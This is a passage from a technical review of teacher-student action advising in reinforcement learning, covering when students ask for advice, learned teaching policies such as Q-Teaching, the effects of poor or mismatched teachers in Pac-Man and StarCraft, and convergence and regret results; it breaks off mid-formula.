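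Ask Important does this fairly well. Ask Uncertain does the reverse because, like Clouse's rule, it treats a small gap as a reason to ask, when a small gap often means that the choice hardly matters. In the table above, a student using Ask Uncertain would have asked only in state 1. The teacher would have found nothing at stake there and given no advice, and all three serious mistakes would have gone uncorrected. Ask Unfamiliar fails less systematically. A position can be new to the student but harmless, and Amir and colleagues suspect that recognizing new positions properly would require a similarity measure designed for the particular task.

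A student that asks for advice in the wrong states uses more of the teacher's attention and also learns more slowly. Suppose, in a made-up example, that in every 100 states the student is about to make 10 mistakes that the teacher would correct. A teacher that watches every state examines 10 states per correction. If the student asks at random in half the states, the teacher sees 5 of the mistakes, so it still examines 10 states per correction and the budget lasts twice as long. If the student asks in 50 states that include 8 of the mistakes, the teacher examines about 6 states per correction. If the student asks in only 30 states that include just one mistake, the teacher examines 30 states per correction, even though it is asked less often. A rule for when to ask saves attention over the whole budget only if mistakes worth correcting are more common in the states it selects than in the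 rest.

This result depends on Pac-Man being a game in which a single wrong move can be fatal. If an agent can undo most of its mistakes, as a mapping robot can, few states would count as important under the teacher's test. Amir and colleagues expect a student in such a setting to do better by asking for advice when it is unsure or in a state it has never visited. They did not test this prediction, but it is plausible.

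### Students with more training, and one with a gap in it

Amir and colleagues also varied how long the student trained alone before the teacher began advising. After 300 episodes instead of 100, the student had better Q-values and could recognize important states more reliably. The joint procedure then required the teacher to examine 92,163 fewer states than mistake correcting did, compared with 7,671 fewer after 100 episodes, and its teaching period was only 10 episodes longer.

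With the more experienced student, the joint procedure saves more than 72,382 states, which is the total that mistake correcting needed with the less experienced one. Mistake correcting must therefore have required the teacher to examine many more states with the better student. A better student makes fewer serious mistakes, so the teacher has to watch for longer to find enough of them to use up its budget. Each state examined also helps the student less, because the student has less left to learn. The joint procedure thus saves the most attention when the student is already experienced, which is also when advice helps least, unless the student's training has left out something important.

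To create that situation, Amir and colleagues trained students for 150 episodes in a version of Pac-Man without power pellets, then moved them to the full game. Without a teacher, these students did not improve during the experiment. They had learned low weights for the features connected with power pellets, so they did not seek the pellets out and never discovered that eating one makes the ghosts edible. With a teacher, they improved quickly. A teacher's limited time may be better used on an agent with a fixed habit from an earlier task than on a beginner, which has no habit to overcome.

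Ask Important remained the best of the student's rules in this test. Ask Unfamiliar did better than before, because positions near a power pellet were both new to the student and important. After 400 episodes, students using it scored lower than those using Ask Uncertain, but their teacher had examined far fewer states. Novelty is a good reason to ask when the new part of the task is also important. A designer may know this in advance if the earlier training omitted that part.

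The joint procedure also requires the student to announce its intended action each time it calls on the teacher. Amir and colleagues found that these announcements, which speed up learning, require more of the teacher's attention. Without them, the teacher advised in every important state it saw and used up its advice budget sooner.

### Asking in other tasks

The survey *Agents Teaching Agents* (Da Silva, Warnell and colleagues, 2020) adopted the two-stage decision as its general description of student-initiated teaching: the student sends a query, and the teacher then judges whether an answer is worthwhile. A student knows what it does not know, but a teacher understands the task better. *Improving Reinforcement Learning with Human Assistance* (2021) lists as an open problem which of them should decide when advice is given. It suggests that a student might estimate the value of each request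 from its own uncertainty, the likely quality of the advice and the resources the advice would require.

The student's rules have done badly in some other tasks. *Learning to Teach in Cooperative Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Omidshafiei, Kim and colleagues, 2018) tested them in small two-agent games, where each agent got advice from a fully trained version of its teammate. In one game, the agents start in a corridor of 17 squares and earn a point by reaching opposite goals. Pairs reached an average final value of 0.56 without advice, 0.53 with Ask Important and zero with Ask Uncertain. Given the spread between runs, there was no real difference between the first two. On a larger 17-by-5 grid, pairs reached 0.42 without advice and zero with either rule.

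Omidshafiei and colleagues put Ask Uncertain among the rules that give too much advice, which fits how the formula behaves early in training, when small gaps are everywhere. The games also made advice of any sort less useful, because the teacher recommended the move it would have made itself, which can be wrong for a partner who needs to go the other way. Mistake correcting did better than both student rules in the corridor and the grid but worse in a third game, where the agents repeatedly choose between two actions. The results are good evidence against using Ask Uncertain with a beginner, but weaker evidence about when a student should ask a teacher whose advice suits it.

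Ask Important's need for a threshold is another obstacle. When the student's Q-values come from a neural network, a fixed threshold of 50 might be far too high before training and far too low afterwards. *Inter-agent Transfer Learning in Communication-constrained Settings* (Boksi and Ravindran, 2024) replaces the fixed threshold for these students with a running average of the gaps seen since the network's last update. The student asks when the gap in its current state is at least that average, which changes with the scale of the network's Q-values. The teacher answers every request, so the amount of attention it gives equals the amount of advice.

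The student could ask in at most 10 percent of its training steps. Boksi and Ravindran compared it with a student that spent the same budget at the very start and with one that had no teacher, and counted the episodes each needed to reach a target score, averaged over five runs:

| Task | No advice | Advice from the start | Ask Important | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swinging up a two-part arm) | 1,400 | 860 | 400 | 35,000 |
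| Mountain Car | 15,000 | 14,300 | 11,200 | 300,000 |
| Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft) | 3,000 | 1,900 | 1,300 | 100,000 |

Both advised students kept the teacher's moves in a separate memory and trained on them repeatedly, so the difference between the last two columns of episodes comes mainly from when the student asked. Importance may not be the cause, because a student that skips some states also spreads its requests over a longer stretch of training, and in Pac-Man spreading advice out had helped some students by itself. Boksi and Ravindran did not include a student that asked at random, the control that Amir and colleagues had used eight years earlier to separate the two effects.

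## Teachers that learn when to advise

Importance advising, mistake correcting and Ask Important all depend on thresholds that researchers found by trying several values. A teacher can instead use reinforcement learning to learn when to advise. It teaches one student after another, receives a reward for useful advice, and adjusts its teaching policy. Researchers then don't have to choose a threshold, but the teacher needs many students to practise on.

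### Teaching as a task of its own

The teacher first learns the game, then uses the resulting Q-values to choose which action to recommend. Learning when to give advice is a second task, with its own states, actions, rewards and Q-values.

The teacher's state has to include everything that could affect whether to advise. Fachantidis and colleagues start with the features that describe the game and add the remaining budget, a measure of the student's progress (such as the episode number), the student's announced action, if any, and whether the student reached its current state by following advice. The budget matters because advice may be worth giving in a position when 900 suggestions remain but not when only one is left.

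A run of the teaching task, called a session, covers many of the student's episodes. It starts with a new student and can last until that student stops improving.

The main difficulty is that the student is part of the teacher's environment and keeps changing, whereas standard reinforcement learning assumes that an action taken in a given state always has the same chances of leading to each outcome. In the five-square corridor, a beginner may go left half the time when the teacher stays silent on square 4, but fifty episodes later the same student almost always goes right.

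Adding the episode number to the state mostly solves this problem, because square 4 in episode 2 and square 4 in episode 52 count as different states. However, the teacher has many more states to learn about, and the same episode number reflects different amounts of progress for fast and slow learners. The process also remains hard to analyze mathematically because, as Fachantidis and colleagues point out, it has no stationary distribution, meaning no fixed long-run share of time spent in each state.

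The teacher's problem also differs from the standard one because of the budget. Fachantidis and colleagues compare advising with exploitation, in which an agent uses the best action it knows, because an obedient student carries out whatever the teacher recommends. Staying silent resembles exploration, since the student may then do anything. An ordinary agent can exploit its knowledge as often as it likes, but the teacher can do so only a fixed number of times. In their example, a partly autonomous robot on a 10-by-10 grid must reach a goal and avoid a damaging square. A remote operator can take control only a few times and must decide where.

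### Rewarding the teacher for the student's performance

Zimmer, Viappiani and Weng took this approach in *Teacher-Student Framework* (2014). Their teacher's state consists of the student's state, the student's announced action, the remaining budget and the episode number. According to Fachantidis and colleagues, the teacher's reward is a modified version of the student's, with a bonus when the student reaches its goal in few steps. Zimmer and his co-authors tested the method only in Mountain Car, where the teacher therefore gets a larger reward if the student leaves the valley quickly.

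They reported that this teacher outperformed Torrey and Taylor's hand-written rules. They also proposed a way for the student to make better use of each suggestion, and this method improved results in Torrey and Taylor's original setting too.

This reward has the advantage of depending on how well the student performs. But the student keeps earning rewards long after the last suggestion, so the teacher has to follow each student to the end of its training to learn how much the advice helped. The bonus also has to suit the task. Da Silva and colleagues add that the teacher must be able to observe the student's rewards, and they question whether the method's benefits make up for poor performance at the start of learning.

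### Q-Teaching

Fachantidis and colleagues wanted a reward that the teacher could calculate as soon as it gave advice. They began with a quantity they call value regret:

R^V = Σ [ max Q\*(s_t, a) − Q\*(s_t, π_t(s_t)) ]

Here π_t(s_t) is the action the student would choose at step t, and Q\* gives the Q-values of the policy the student will have once it finishes learning. The sum is the total value the student loses through its mistakes while learning.

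The standard of comparison is the student's own final policy because the student may be unable to sustain the policy of a better teacher. For example, suppose the teacher can distinguish positions A and B, but the student's features represent both as the same position, C. The student can learn only one preferred action for C, so advice cannot teach it to act differently in A and B.

Nobody knows the student's final Q-values while it is still learning, so the algorithm, Q-Teaching, uses the teacher's instead. At each step:

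1. The teacher finds a\*, the action with its highest Q-value in the student's current state.
2. It chooses a baseline action â for comparison. In one version, â is the action the student has announced. In the other, it is the action with the teacher's lowest Q-value, as in importance advising.
3. The teacher compares its teaching Q-values for advising and staying silent. It usually takes the option with the higher value and sometimes picks one at random.
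4. If the teacher advises, the student carries out a\* and the budget falls by one. Otherwise the student chooses its own action.
5. The teacher observes the result and can use it to update its Q-values for the game, so its advice may improve while it teaches.
6. If the teacher advised, its reward r_T is Q(s, a\*) − Q(s, â). If it stayed silent, r_T is zero.
7. The teacher updates the teaching Q-value of the option it took, a_T, by the Q-learning rule:

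Q_T(s, a_T) ← Q_T(s, a_T) + α [ r_T + γ max Q_T(s′, a) − Q_T(s, a_T) ]

The session ends when the budget runs out or the student reaches the episode by which the researchers expect it to have finished learning.

Because the teacher receives no reward for withholding advice, it can move on to a new student as soon as it has given its last suggestion. Fachantidis and colleagues also tried rewarding the teacher for steps without advice in preliminary experiments, but these steps were so much more common than steps with advice that their rewards overwhelmed those for advising.

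### One update in numbers

In the empty corridor from the earlier Pac-Man example, the teacher's Q-values are 300 for "up" and 290 for "down". The teacher has one suggestion left and uses the worst action as its baseline. Its teaching Q-values for advising and staying silent are both 50, α is 0.1 and γ is 0.9. In the next state, a valuable pellet is within reach, and the teaching Q-value for using the last suggestion there is 200.

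If the teacher advises in the corridor, its reward is 300 − 290 = 10. The advice uses up the budget and ends the session, so there is no later reward to add. The teaching Q-value for advising becomes 50 + 0.1 × (10 − 50) = 46.

If the teacher stays silent, it receives zero reward but keeps the suggestion. The teaching Q-value for silence becomes 50 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.9 × 200 − 50) = 63. Silence will then have the higher Q-value the next time the teacher is in this situation.

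Staying silent is valuable only because the teacher could use the saved suggestion to greater effect later. With 500 suggestions left, the teacher would give up much less by using one in the corridor. The worst-action version therefore works like importance advising with a threshold that can change with the remaining budget.

The choice of baseline matters when the student already intends to take the right action. In state B of the same example, the student intends to go up, away from the ghost. Advising "up" there earns the teacher 400 − 100 = 300 if the baseline is the worst action, but nothing if it is the action the student announced. With the worst action as the baseline, the teacher could earn 300 every time it gave this advice, even though the student never needed it.

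The student's announced action is a more accurate baseline, but using it makes the teacher's reward change as the student learns. The same advice in the same state earns 300 while the student intends to go down and nothing once the student has learned to go up. Fachantidis and colleagues attribute this version's disappointing results to the changing reward. They expect this version to need much more training and better information about the student than the episode number, the only measure of progress they gave it.

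### Learned teachers and tuned rules in Pac-Man

Fachantidis and colleagues compared both versions of Q-Teaching with Zimmer's method and the hand-written rules. All the teachers recommended actions from the same trained policy, so the results reflect the timing of advice rather than its quality, which can vary with how consistently a teacher plays. Each learning teacher practised for 500 sessions. The table shows the student's mean score over 1,000 training episodes, averaged over 30 trials, and the episode by which the advice budget ran out. The weaker student uses 16 features and the stronger one uses 7.

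| Teacher | Student announces actions? | Weaker student | Budget gone by | Stronger student | Budget gone by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zimmer's method | yes | 2,145 | episode 17 | 3,218 | episode 8 |
| Q-Teaching, worst action | yes | 2,103 | episode 31 | 3,235 | episode 13 |
| Q-Teaching, announced action | yes | 2,062 | episode 4 | 3,222 | episode 11 |
| Mistake correcting, tuned | yes | 2,086 | episode 20 | 3,430 | episode 240 |
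| Q-Teaching, worst action | no | 2,048 | episode 4 | 3,116 | episode 12 |
| Importance advising, tuned | no | 2,027 | episode 10 | 3,162 | episode 30 |

For the weaker student, Zimmer's method came first, significantly ahead of Q-Teaching. But the best and worst teachers in the table differ by only 118 points, about 6 percent, as expected for a student that benefits from almost any schedule.

For the stronger student, tuned mistake correcting beat the best learned teacher by 195 points and was significantly better than every other method. The three learned teachers that knew the student's intentions did not differ significantly. When the student did not announce its actions, Q-Teaching, which learns when to advise instead of using a hand-tuned threshold, performed about as well as importance advising with both students.

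The timing of the advice probably explains the stronger student's result. Mistake correcting spread its advice over 240 episodes, while the learned teachers ran out after 8 to 13. Early advice had also done little for this kind of student in 2013.

One possible reason for the haste is the discount factor in the teacher's update. Even with γ at 0.999, a reward 10,000 steps away (five full-length games) counts for less than a ten-thousandth of an immediate one. A teacher that discounts rewards at every step therefore has almost no incentive to save advice for the hundredth episode.

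The learned teachers also had little chance to learn the value of late advice. At the start of training, the Q-Teaching teacher chose at random half the time, so it advised in at least a quarter of the states and used up its budget within a few games, after which the session ended. With the stronger student, sessions lasted only 22 to 28 episodes on average, so the teacher rarely encountered a well-advanced student. Zimmer's teacher watched all 1,000 episodes but probably had no advice left for most of them.

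The comparison is also an imperfect test of Zimmer's method. A bonus for finishing quickly makes sense in Mountain Car, but a short game of Pac-Man means a ghost has caught the player, so the version tested presumably used a different reward from the original.

### The cost of training a teacher

Zimmer's method needed all 1,000 of a student's episodes for each session, so 500 sessions took 500,000 episodes. The worst-action version of Q-Teaching needed 18 to 42 episodes per session, depending on the student and whether it announced its actions, so 500 sessions took 9,000 to 21,000. With 500,000 episodes, Q-Teaching could have run at least 11,900 sessions, and its results might then have been better.

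Neither method is worth using for a single student, since even the learned teacher that needs the least training takes more practice than ten Pac-Man students learning alone. Training could be worthwhile if one teacher served many students. If a learned teacher saved each student 100 episodes compared with the best hand-written rule, Q-Teaching would make up for its training episodes after 90 to 210 students, and Zimmer's method after 5,000. In the Pac-Man results, however, only the weaker student did better with a learned teacher than with mistake correcting, so the stronger student had no savings to offset the training.

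Tuning hand-written rules also takes training episodes. At 1,000 episodes per run, a threshold search like the one in 2013 would take 300,000 episodes, far more than Q-Teaching needed. A rough search with one run for each of the ten thresholds would take only 10,000. If students cannot announce their actions, mistake correcting is unavailable, and the choice is between tuning importance advising and training a Q-Teaching teacher. These two options take about the same effort and work about equally well.

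To serve many students, a teaching policy must also work for students it was not trained on. Fachantidis and colleagues argue that the worst-action version can do this because its reward does not depend directly on what the student does. They left tests with several students and with different budgets to future work. The episode number could mislead a teacher trained on slow learners, which may mistake a fast learner in its twentieth episode for a beginner.

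Training can also be worthwhile when practice students are easier to obtain than the real student. A teacher could practise on simulated students before advising a robot, provided the simulated students make similar mistakes. For human students, *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) describes learning from records of past tutoring, which avoids the ethical and practical problems of experimenting on live students. In some of these tutoring systems, students choose between solving a problem, studying a worked example and working with a partner, and the system overrides the choice only if it conflicts with a learned policy. This resembles mistake correcting, and having students announce their choices adds no burden because they have to choose openly anyway. The reward for learning such policies is usually the student's eventual learning gain, which is closer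 to Zimmer's reward than to Q-Teaching's.

### Later proposals

A later paper, *Reinforcement Teaching* (2022), suggests ways around the weaknesses of these two methods. It presents a general method for training a teacher to improve another program's learning, not specifically through action advice. The teacher learns to represent the student's current condition from how the student responds to inputs, and this representation could replace the episode number as a measure of progress. The teacher's reward also takes account of the student's learning progress. In action advising, such a reward could give the teacher earlier feedback than Zimmer's while still depending on whether the student improves.

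*Student/Teacher Advising through Reward Augmentation* (2020) has the teacher add to the student's reward instead of naming an action. It proposes replacing the fixed budget with a penalty for each piece of feedback. In the corridor example, a penalty of 50 per suggestion would change the reward for advising from 10 to −40, giving the teacher a reason to stay silent even with unlimited advice. The size of the penalty would then determine the total amount of advice. For a human teacher, someone would still have to decide how to measure the value of the teacher's attention in game points.

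Researchers still use hand-written rules for when to advise. *Expert-Free Online Transfer Learning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists early advising, mistake correcting and predictive advising among the strategies for spending a budget. *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding* (2026) keeps its simulated advisors' frequency of advice at 0.5 throughout, as a reference setting for comparing other parts of the method. Other researchers have had teams of agents learn when to advise one another. *When and What to Teach* (2026) applies the budget to whole tasks, deciding after each failure by a web-browsing agent whether to call on the teacher.

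## What happens when the teacher is poor or mismatched

The rules described so far determine when to give advice. They do little to protect the student from advice that is wrong, or that is right for the teacher but wrong for the student. In 2014, Taylor and colleagues tested a bad teacher in a small battle from the strategy game StarCraft.

### Learning to lose quickly

The student controls a Marine, a soldier with a gun, and fights a Zergling, a creature that can attack only at close range. The Zergling always wins a close fight, so the Marine has to shoot from behind a barrier and kill the Zergling before it gets around.

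The student loses 0.3 points at every step. When either the student or the Zergling dies, the student also receives its own remaining health minus the Zergling's. A clean win scores about 20 points, and walking up to the Zergling and dying scores about −15. A student that wanders around until the limit of 1,000 steps scores −300.

Taylor and colleagues trained a good teacher for 500 episodes and a poor one for 200. The good teacher averaged 16.2 points. The poor one averaged −10.7, roughly the score of a player who wins one fight in eight and dies quickly in the rest. Each teacher could make 50 suggestions. Because the simulation was slow, each learning curve averages only 15 students, each trained for 400 episodes.

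With the good teacher, every rule for timing advice beat learning alone, and mistake correcting worked best. The students typically learned to kill the Zergling from cover without being hurt. With the poor teacher, the rules ranked in much the same order, but the students learned to walk up to the Zergling and die. Taylor and colleagues write that these students eventually outscored their teacher. That is hard to reconcile with the scores they report, which are −15 for a quick death and −10.7 for the teacher.

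A quick death scores much better than −300, so the learning curve rises steeply as a student discovers it. This rise increases the area under the curve and so looks like a benefit, but according to Taylor and colleagues, discovering the quick death made the winning strategy much harder to learn.

Alternate advising, which spaces suggestions at regular intervals, did significantly worse with the poor teacher. Taylor and colleagues suggest that a poor teacher has a greater need for a criterion, such as state importance, to decide when to advise. But early advising also lacks such a criterion, and it did well. Another possible reason is that early advising has the student follow many of the teacher's suggestions in a row, whereas under alternate advising the student chooses its own actions between suggestions and may disrupt what the teacher was attempting. Taylor and colleagues did not test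 this explanation, but a later study in Pac-Man makes it more plausible.

### The best player was not the best teacher

Fachantidis and colleagues trained six Pac-Man teachers and had each play 500 games alone. Five used Q-learning with different discount factors, so they differed widely in how much they valued distant rewards. The sixth used R-learning, which has no discount factor and values an action by how far the rewards that follow exceed the policy's average reward. The last column gives the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean.

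| Teacher | Mean score | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, γ = 0.9 | 3,634 | 1,190 | 0.33 |
| Q-learning, γ = 0.05 | 2,754 | 1,133 | 0.44 |
| Q-learning, γ = 0.2 | 2,668 | 1,254 | 0.47 |
| Q-learning, γ = 0.999 | 2,608 | 730 | 0.28 |
| Q-learning, γ = 0.6 | 2,585 | 1,241 | 0.48 |
| R-learning | 2,493 | 698 | 0.28 |

Each teacher then advised five kinds of student, one for each discount factor, over 30 trials per pair. The teacher gave one suggestion every four steps until it had given 1,000. The Q-learner with γ = 0.999 was the most helpful teacher. The R-learner was almost as helpful and improved every kind of student, although it was the worst player of the six. Some other pairings produced negative transfer, and matching the teacher's design to the student's did not prevent it. Students with γ = 0.2 did significantly worse with a γ = 0.2 teacher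 than alone.

The two best teachers also had the steadiest scores. To check whether this was a coincidence, Fachantidis and colleagues trained 30 Q-learning teachers with identical settings, whose policies differed because their games had gone differently. The coefficient of variation of a teacher's scores had a correlation of −0.3 with its student's average score, so steadier players tended to be better teachers. The teacher's own mean score had a correlation of +0.3 with the student's average score.

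Only the first correlation was statistically significant, and that was in a one-tailed test; the second narrowly missed significance. Because the two correlations are equal in size, they cannot show that steadiness is a better guide than skill. The two measures also overlap, since the coefficient includes the mean score. A correlation of 0.3 accounts for only about 9 percent of the variation in rank. The study gives good reason not to choose a teacher by its score alone, but steadiness is only a weak guide to use instead.

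In *Improving interactive reinforcement learning*, Cruz, Magg and colleagues also studied what makes a good teacher. They found that students learned faster and collected more reward with a "polymath" teacher than with a specialist.

### Why an expert's best move can be bad advice

A teacher's Q-values are accurate only if the teacher's policy chooses every later action. A student usually returns to its own policy after taking the advised action, so those values no longer apply. As Fachantidis and colleagues point out, the error is largest early in training, when the student needs the most help and its policy differs most from the teacher's.

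Suppose a player reaches a fork where a safe path leads to 40 points and a bridge leads to 100. Crossing the bridge takes three correct moves in a row, and any mistake ends the game with no points. An expert teacher always crosses safely, so its Q-values are 100 for the bridge and 40 for the path. It advises the bridge, and the gap of 60 makes the fork look like an important place to give advice.

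A novice that gets each of the bridge's three difficult moves right half the time will cross once in eight attempts on average. The bridge is then worth 12.5 points to the novice, so advice to take it lowers its expected score by 27.5 points. The bridge becomes the better choice only when the novice gets each move right about 74 percent of the time. A teacher with four suggestions could use them in a row, at the fork and on each difficult move, to take the novice safely across. If it advises only at every fourth step, the novice gets help at the fork but faces all three difficult moves alone.

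The novice may also learn to keep choosing the path, even once it could have learned to cross the bridge. If its Q-values start at 0, a failed crossing leaves the value of the bridge unchanged, while one trip along the path raises the value of the path. Teachers with steady scores may rely less on plans like crossing the bridge, which would explain why they tend to teach better.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, analyse a similar problem for people who follow a program's recommendations only some of the time. In their example, the program sends the person into a situation they normally avoid, such as prescribing an unfamiliar treatment, where their usual next step is a mistake. With a discount factor of 0.5, the person earns 0.5 without advice and 0.55 by following all of it. Someone who follows it with probability θ at each step earns

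0.5 + θ(θ − 0.95)

At θ = 0.5 this is 0.275, just over half of what the person earned without advice. The recommendations help only if the person follows them more than 95 percent of the time. As the discount factor approaches 1, the loss grows without limit.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet propose choosing recommendations that are best for someone who will follow only a share θ of them. In their example, the program should recommend the unfamiliar option only if θ exceeds 0.9, and otherwise recommend what the person already does. An advice budget has much the same effect as a low θ, because the student acts alone whenever the teacher gives no advice. But their model leaves out learning, and a student can recover from bad advice through later experience.

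### Why a limited amount of bad advice should do no lasting harm

Zhan and Taylor (2015), in *Online Transfer Learning in Reinforcement Learning Domains*, proved that a student using Q-learning or Sarsa still reaches the correct Q-values after any finite amount of advice, however bad. For a student that keeps its Q-values in a table, the proof assumes that the student tries every action in every state infinitely often. The learning rate α must also shrink at a suitable pace:

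Σ α_t = ∞ and Σ α_t² < ∞

The sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on meets both conditions. Its sum grows without limit, so later experience can correct an early error of any size. The sum of its squares stays below 2, so random fluctuations die away. A Sarsa student must also explore less and less over time, until it almost always takes the action with the highest Q-value.

Bad advice on a limited budget cannot lower the student's final performance. A budget of 1,000 affects only 1,000 steps, and without them the student still tries every action infinitely often, so the standard convergence results apply. For the same reason, good advice cannot raise final performance. Even unlimited advice would not lower it if the student kept trying every action.

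Students that compute Q-values from weighted features need stricter conditions. Sarsa requires that a small change in the weights cause only a small change in the policy. Ordinary ε-greedy exploration does not meet this condition, because a tiny change in the weights can alter which action has the highest Q-value. Zhan and Taylor add a more general theorem for any algorithm whose Q-values eventually stop changing. But Q-values can stop changing while they are still wrong, so this theorem does not guarantee that a badly advised student ends up with the same policy as an unadvised one.

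The experiments tested these claims with teachers that recommended the best action, a random action or the worst action. One task was a row of 50 squares in which the student lost a point for every step until it reached the far end, and the other was Pac-Man. The budget was 1,000 suggestions in both tasks.

| Teacher's advice | Row: final score | Row: total score | Pac-Man: final score | Pac-Man: total score |
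|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best action | −54.0 | −29,007 | 3,747 | 341,791 |
| Random action | −54.6 | −41,671 | 3,650 | 313,151 |
| Worst action | −54.3 | −43,965 | 3,775 | 307,926 |
| None | −54.1 | −42,355 | 3,767 | 318,073 |

The students' final scores are close, and better advice did not consistently lead to higher ones. In Pac-Man, students of the worst teacher finished highest. But bad advice did lower students' total scores over the course of training. In the row of squares, the worst teacher lowered the total by about 1,600 points, and the best raised it by over 13,000. In Pac-Man, the worst advice lowered the total by 3 percent, and the best raised it by 7 percent.

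### Why the StarCraft students did not recover

The StarCraft experiment did not meet the proof's conditions, so it does not contradict the proof. Its students kept α fixed at 0.15, so the sum of α² grows without limit. They also kept exploring at a fixed rate of 5 percent and computed Q-values from features. These differences cannot fully explain the result, because the good teacher's students had the same settings and learned to win. Zhan and Taylor's students also used fixed rates but recovered.

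The main difference is that the proof allows unlimited time for recovery, while the experiment ended after 400 episodes. A student that has learned to die quickly must find its way to the barrier and shoot from there, and it leaves its usual route only when it explores. With seven actions and 5 percent exploration, it picks any particular exploratory action about once in 140 steps. If it needed three particular ones in a row, the chance would be about one in 2.7 million. Quick deaths also shorten episodes, leaving little time to explore, and a failed attempt to do something else could lose it up to 300 points.

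A badly advised student recovers more easily in Pac-Man because food is spread all over the maze, so it soon earns rewards for better moves. *Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty* (2020) reports that students can get stuck even in a simple task when rewards are rare. Finite advice can therefore be harmless if training continues indefinitely but still ruin any training run of practical length.

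### Several teachers and the cost of bad ones

Zhan, Bou Ammar and Taylor (2016), in *Theoretically-Grounded Policy Advice from Multiple Teachers in Reinforcement Learning Settings*, therefore studied what bad advice costs during learning. They measured regret, the reward a learner loses over T steps compared with the best possible policy. Their student has several teachers and learns as follows:

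1. In each new state, every teacher names an action, and the student stores the one with the most votes.
2. The student acts for a fixed number of steps, following the stored votes with probability β_i and its own policy otherwise.
3. It uses everything it has observed to estimate how the task works. It then computes a new policy from the most favourable estimate that the data still allow.
4. It lowers β_i and returns to step 2, so the teachers' influence fades.

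The effect of the teachers depends on the regret ratio ρ, which is the regret from following them divided by the regret from learning alone. It is 0 for perfect teachers and above 1 for teachers that do worse than the student would by itself, which is how Zhan and colleagues define negative transfer. They show that, with high probability, the student's regret has an upper bound proportional to

(1 − β + ρβ) · H · |S| · √( |A| · T · log(|A|T/δ) )

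|S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, H is the limit on how much the starting state can matter, δ is the chance that the bound fails, and β is the smallest share of control the teachers have in any round. Everything after the bracket is the bound for a student learning alone. If β = 0.5, perfect teachers lower the bound by 50%, and teachers with ρ = 2 raise it by 50%.

In the experiments, β_i was 0.5 in the first round and halved in each of the next nine, so β was about 0.001. At that value, perfect teachers lower the bound by only 0.1%, yet their students had no regret. A higher bound also does not prove that a student will do worse. The formula is consistent with the intuition that good teachers help and bad ones hurt, but it is a poor guide to the size of either effect.

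The regret ratio also changes with time. A teacher that always makes the same mistakes loses reward at a constant rate, while the learner's regret bound grows with the square root of T, ignoring the logarithmic factor. Suppose following the teacher loses 0.1 points per step and learning alone loses 10√T points in total. After 2,500 steps the losses are 250 and 500, so ρ is 0.5. They are equal after 10,000 steps, and after 40,000 steps ρ is 2. Any imperfect teacher eventually does worse than a student that keeps improving, so the teacher's influence has to fade.

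In tests on a combination lock, a grid of four rooms and a puzzle game, students whose teachers advised random actions or the worst action did worse than students without advice, but still learned the best policy. The students' method of exploring probably helped, because planning from the most favourable estimate leads a student towards options it has not yet ruled out. An earlier method that could only choose among its teachers' policies learned nothing when all of those policies were very bad.

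### Voting, refusing and unreliable advisors

A majority vote helps if most teachers are right and their mistakes differ. If three teachers choose independently between two actions and each is right 70 percent of the time, the majority is right 78 percent of the time, but if each is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority is right only 35 percent. Voting does not correct mismatch, because three experts would all send the novice across the bridge. The version Zhan and colleagues used also requires every teacher to advise in every state, which is impossible in a game as large as Pac-Man.

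They also advise the student to ignore a teacher it knows to be poor, but the student may not be able to tell that a teacher is poor. Their formal test for negative transfer between tasks amounts to checking whether the teacher's policy would earn less reward in the new task than the policy the student would otherwise learn. As they acknowledge, this requires evaluating the teacher's policy in the new task, which usually takes substantial resources. A student that judged the teacher by comparison with its own early results could also be misled. In StarCraft, the poor teacher fell about 31 points short of a clean win, roughly a tenth of a wandering student's shortfall of about 320, so the teacher would have looked well worth following.

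In *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning*, Mesto and Cruz (2025) varied how often teachers were right. Their student moved around a grid where the goal changed position every ten episodes, and consulted whichever of five teachers specialized in the current goal. That teacher gave advice with a fixed probability at each step. When it was wrong, it recommended the worst action.

Without a teacher, the student reached the goal in 18 percent of episodes. With a teacher that always answered and was always right, it succeeded in 85 percent. When the probabilities that the teacher answered and that its advice was right were both 0.6, the student succeeded in 52 percent of episodes. When both were 0.2, it succeeded in 18 percent, the same as without a teacher. Mesto and Cruz conclude that advice fails when either probability is below about 0.6.

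The accuracy threshold follows largely from the design. If correct advice moves the student one square closer to the goal and wrong advice moves it one square further away, a student following the advice makes no net progress unless the advice is right more than half the time. Mesto and Cruz tested accuracy only in steps of 0.2, so the true threshold could lie anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. It would probably be lower for advisors whose mistakes were random. *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding* makes a milder comparison, between an advisor that is always right and one that is right 90 percent of the time.

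In a second experiment, the student chose among five teachers that had learned the same task with different rewards. It picked the one with the smallest reward for reaching the goal 93 percent of the time, which Mesto and Cruz interpret as a preference for caution. They explain that this teacher's small penalty for each step led to a higher total reward early on, when the student often failed. But another teacher had an even smaller penalty and a larger goal reward, and the student hardly ever chose it. The selection rule added up all the reward earned under each teacher, so a teacher that led early could be chosen more often and extend its lead. The result suggests a problem with choosing teachers by total reward more than a preference for cautious teachers.

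In *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (2025), the advisor gives an opinion about a state, such as that a certain square is probably harmful, and the student becomes less likely to move there. This lets an uncertain advisor influence the student without dictating its action. Advice that is too general can do harm. In *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2025), telling a student in advance to go up whenever it was on a ladder made learning markedly worse, even in a game without threats. In a separate block-stacking task, students that asked an expert for help where they were unsure learned better than students without advice.

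## Agents that advise each other while all are still learning

Most of the teachers described so far had finished learning before they gave advice. Some teams of agents instead start a task together, with no expert among them. In 2017, da Silva and colleagues argued that such agents can still help one another because they learn different things at different times. One agent may have explored a region that another is just entering. An agent may also join a team that has already been training, or learn with a weaker algorithm than its teammates.

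Their agents have no fixed roles. Whichever agent asks for advice at a given step is the student for that step, and any agent that answers is a teacher.

### Two budgets and two probabilities

Each agent has one budget for receiving advice and another for giving it. Before a move, an agent with some asking budget left may broadcast its state to its teammates. It does so with probability

P_ask(s) = (1 + v_a)^(−√n(s))

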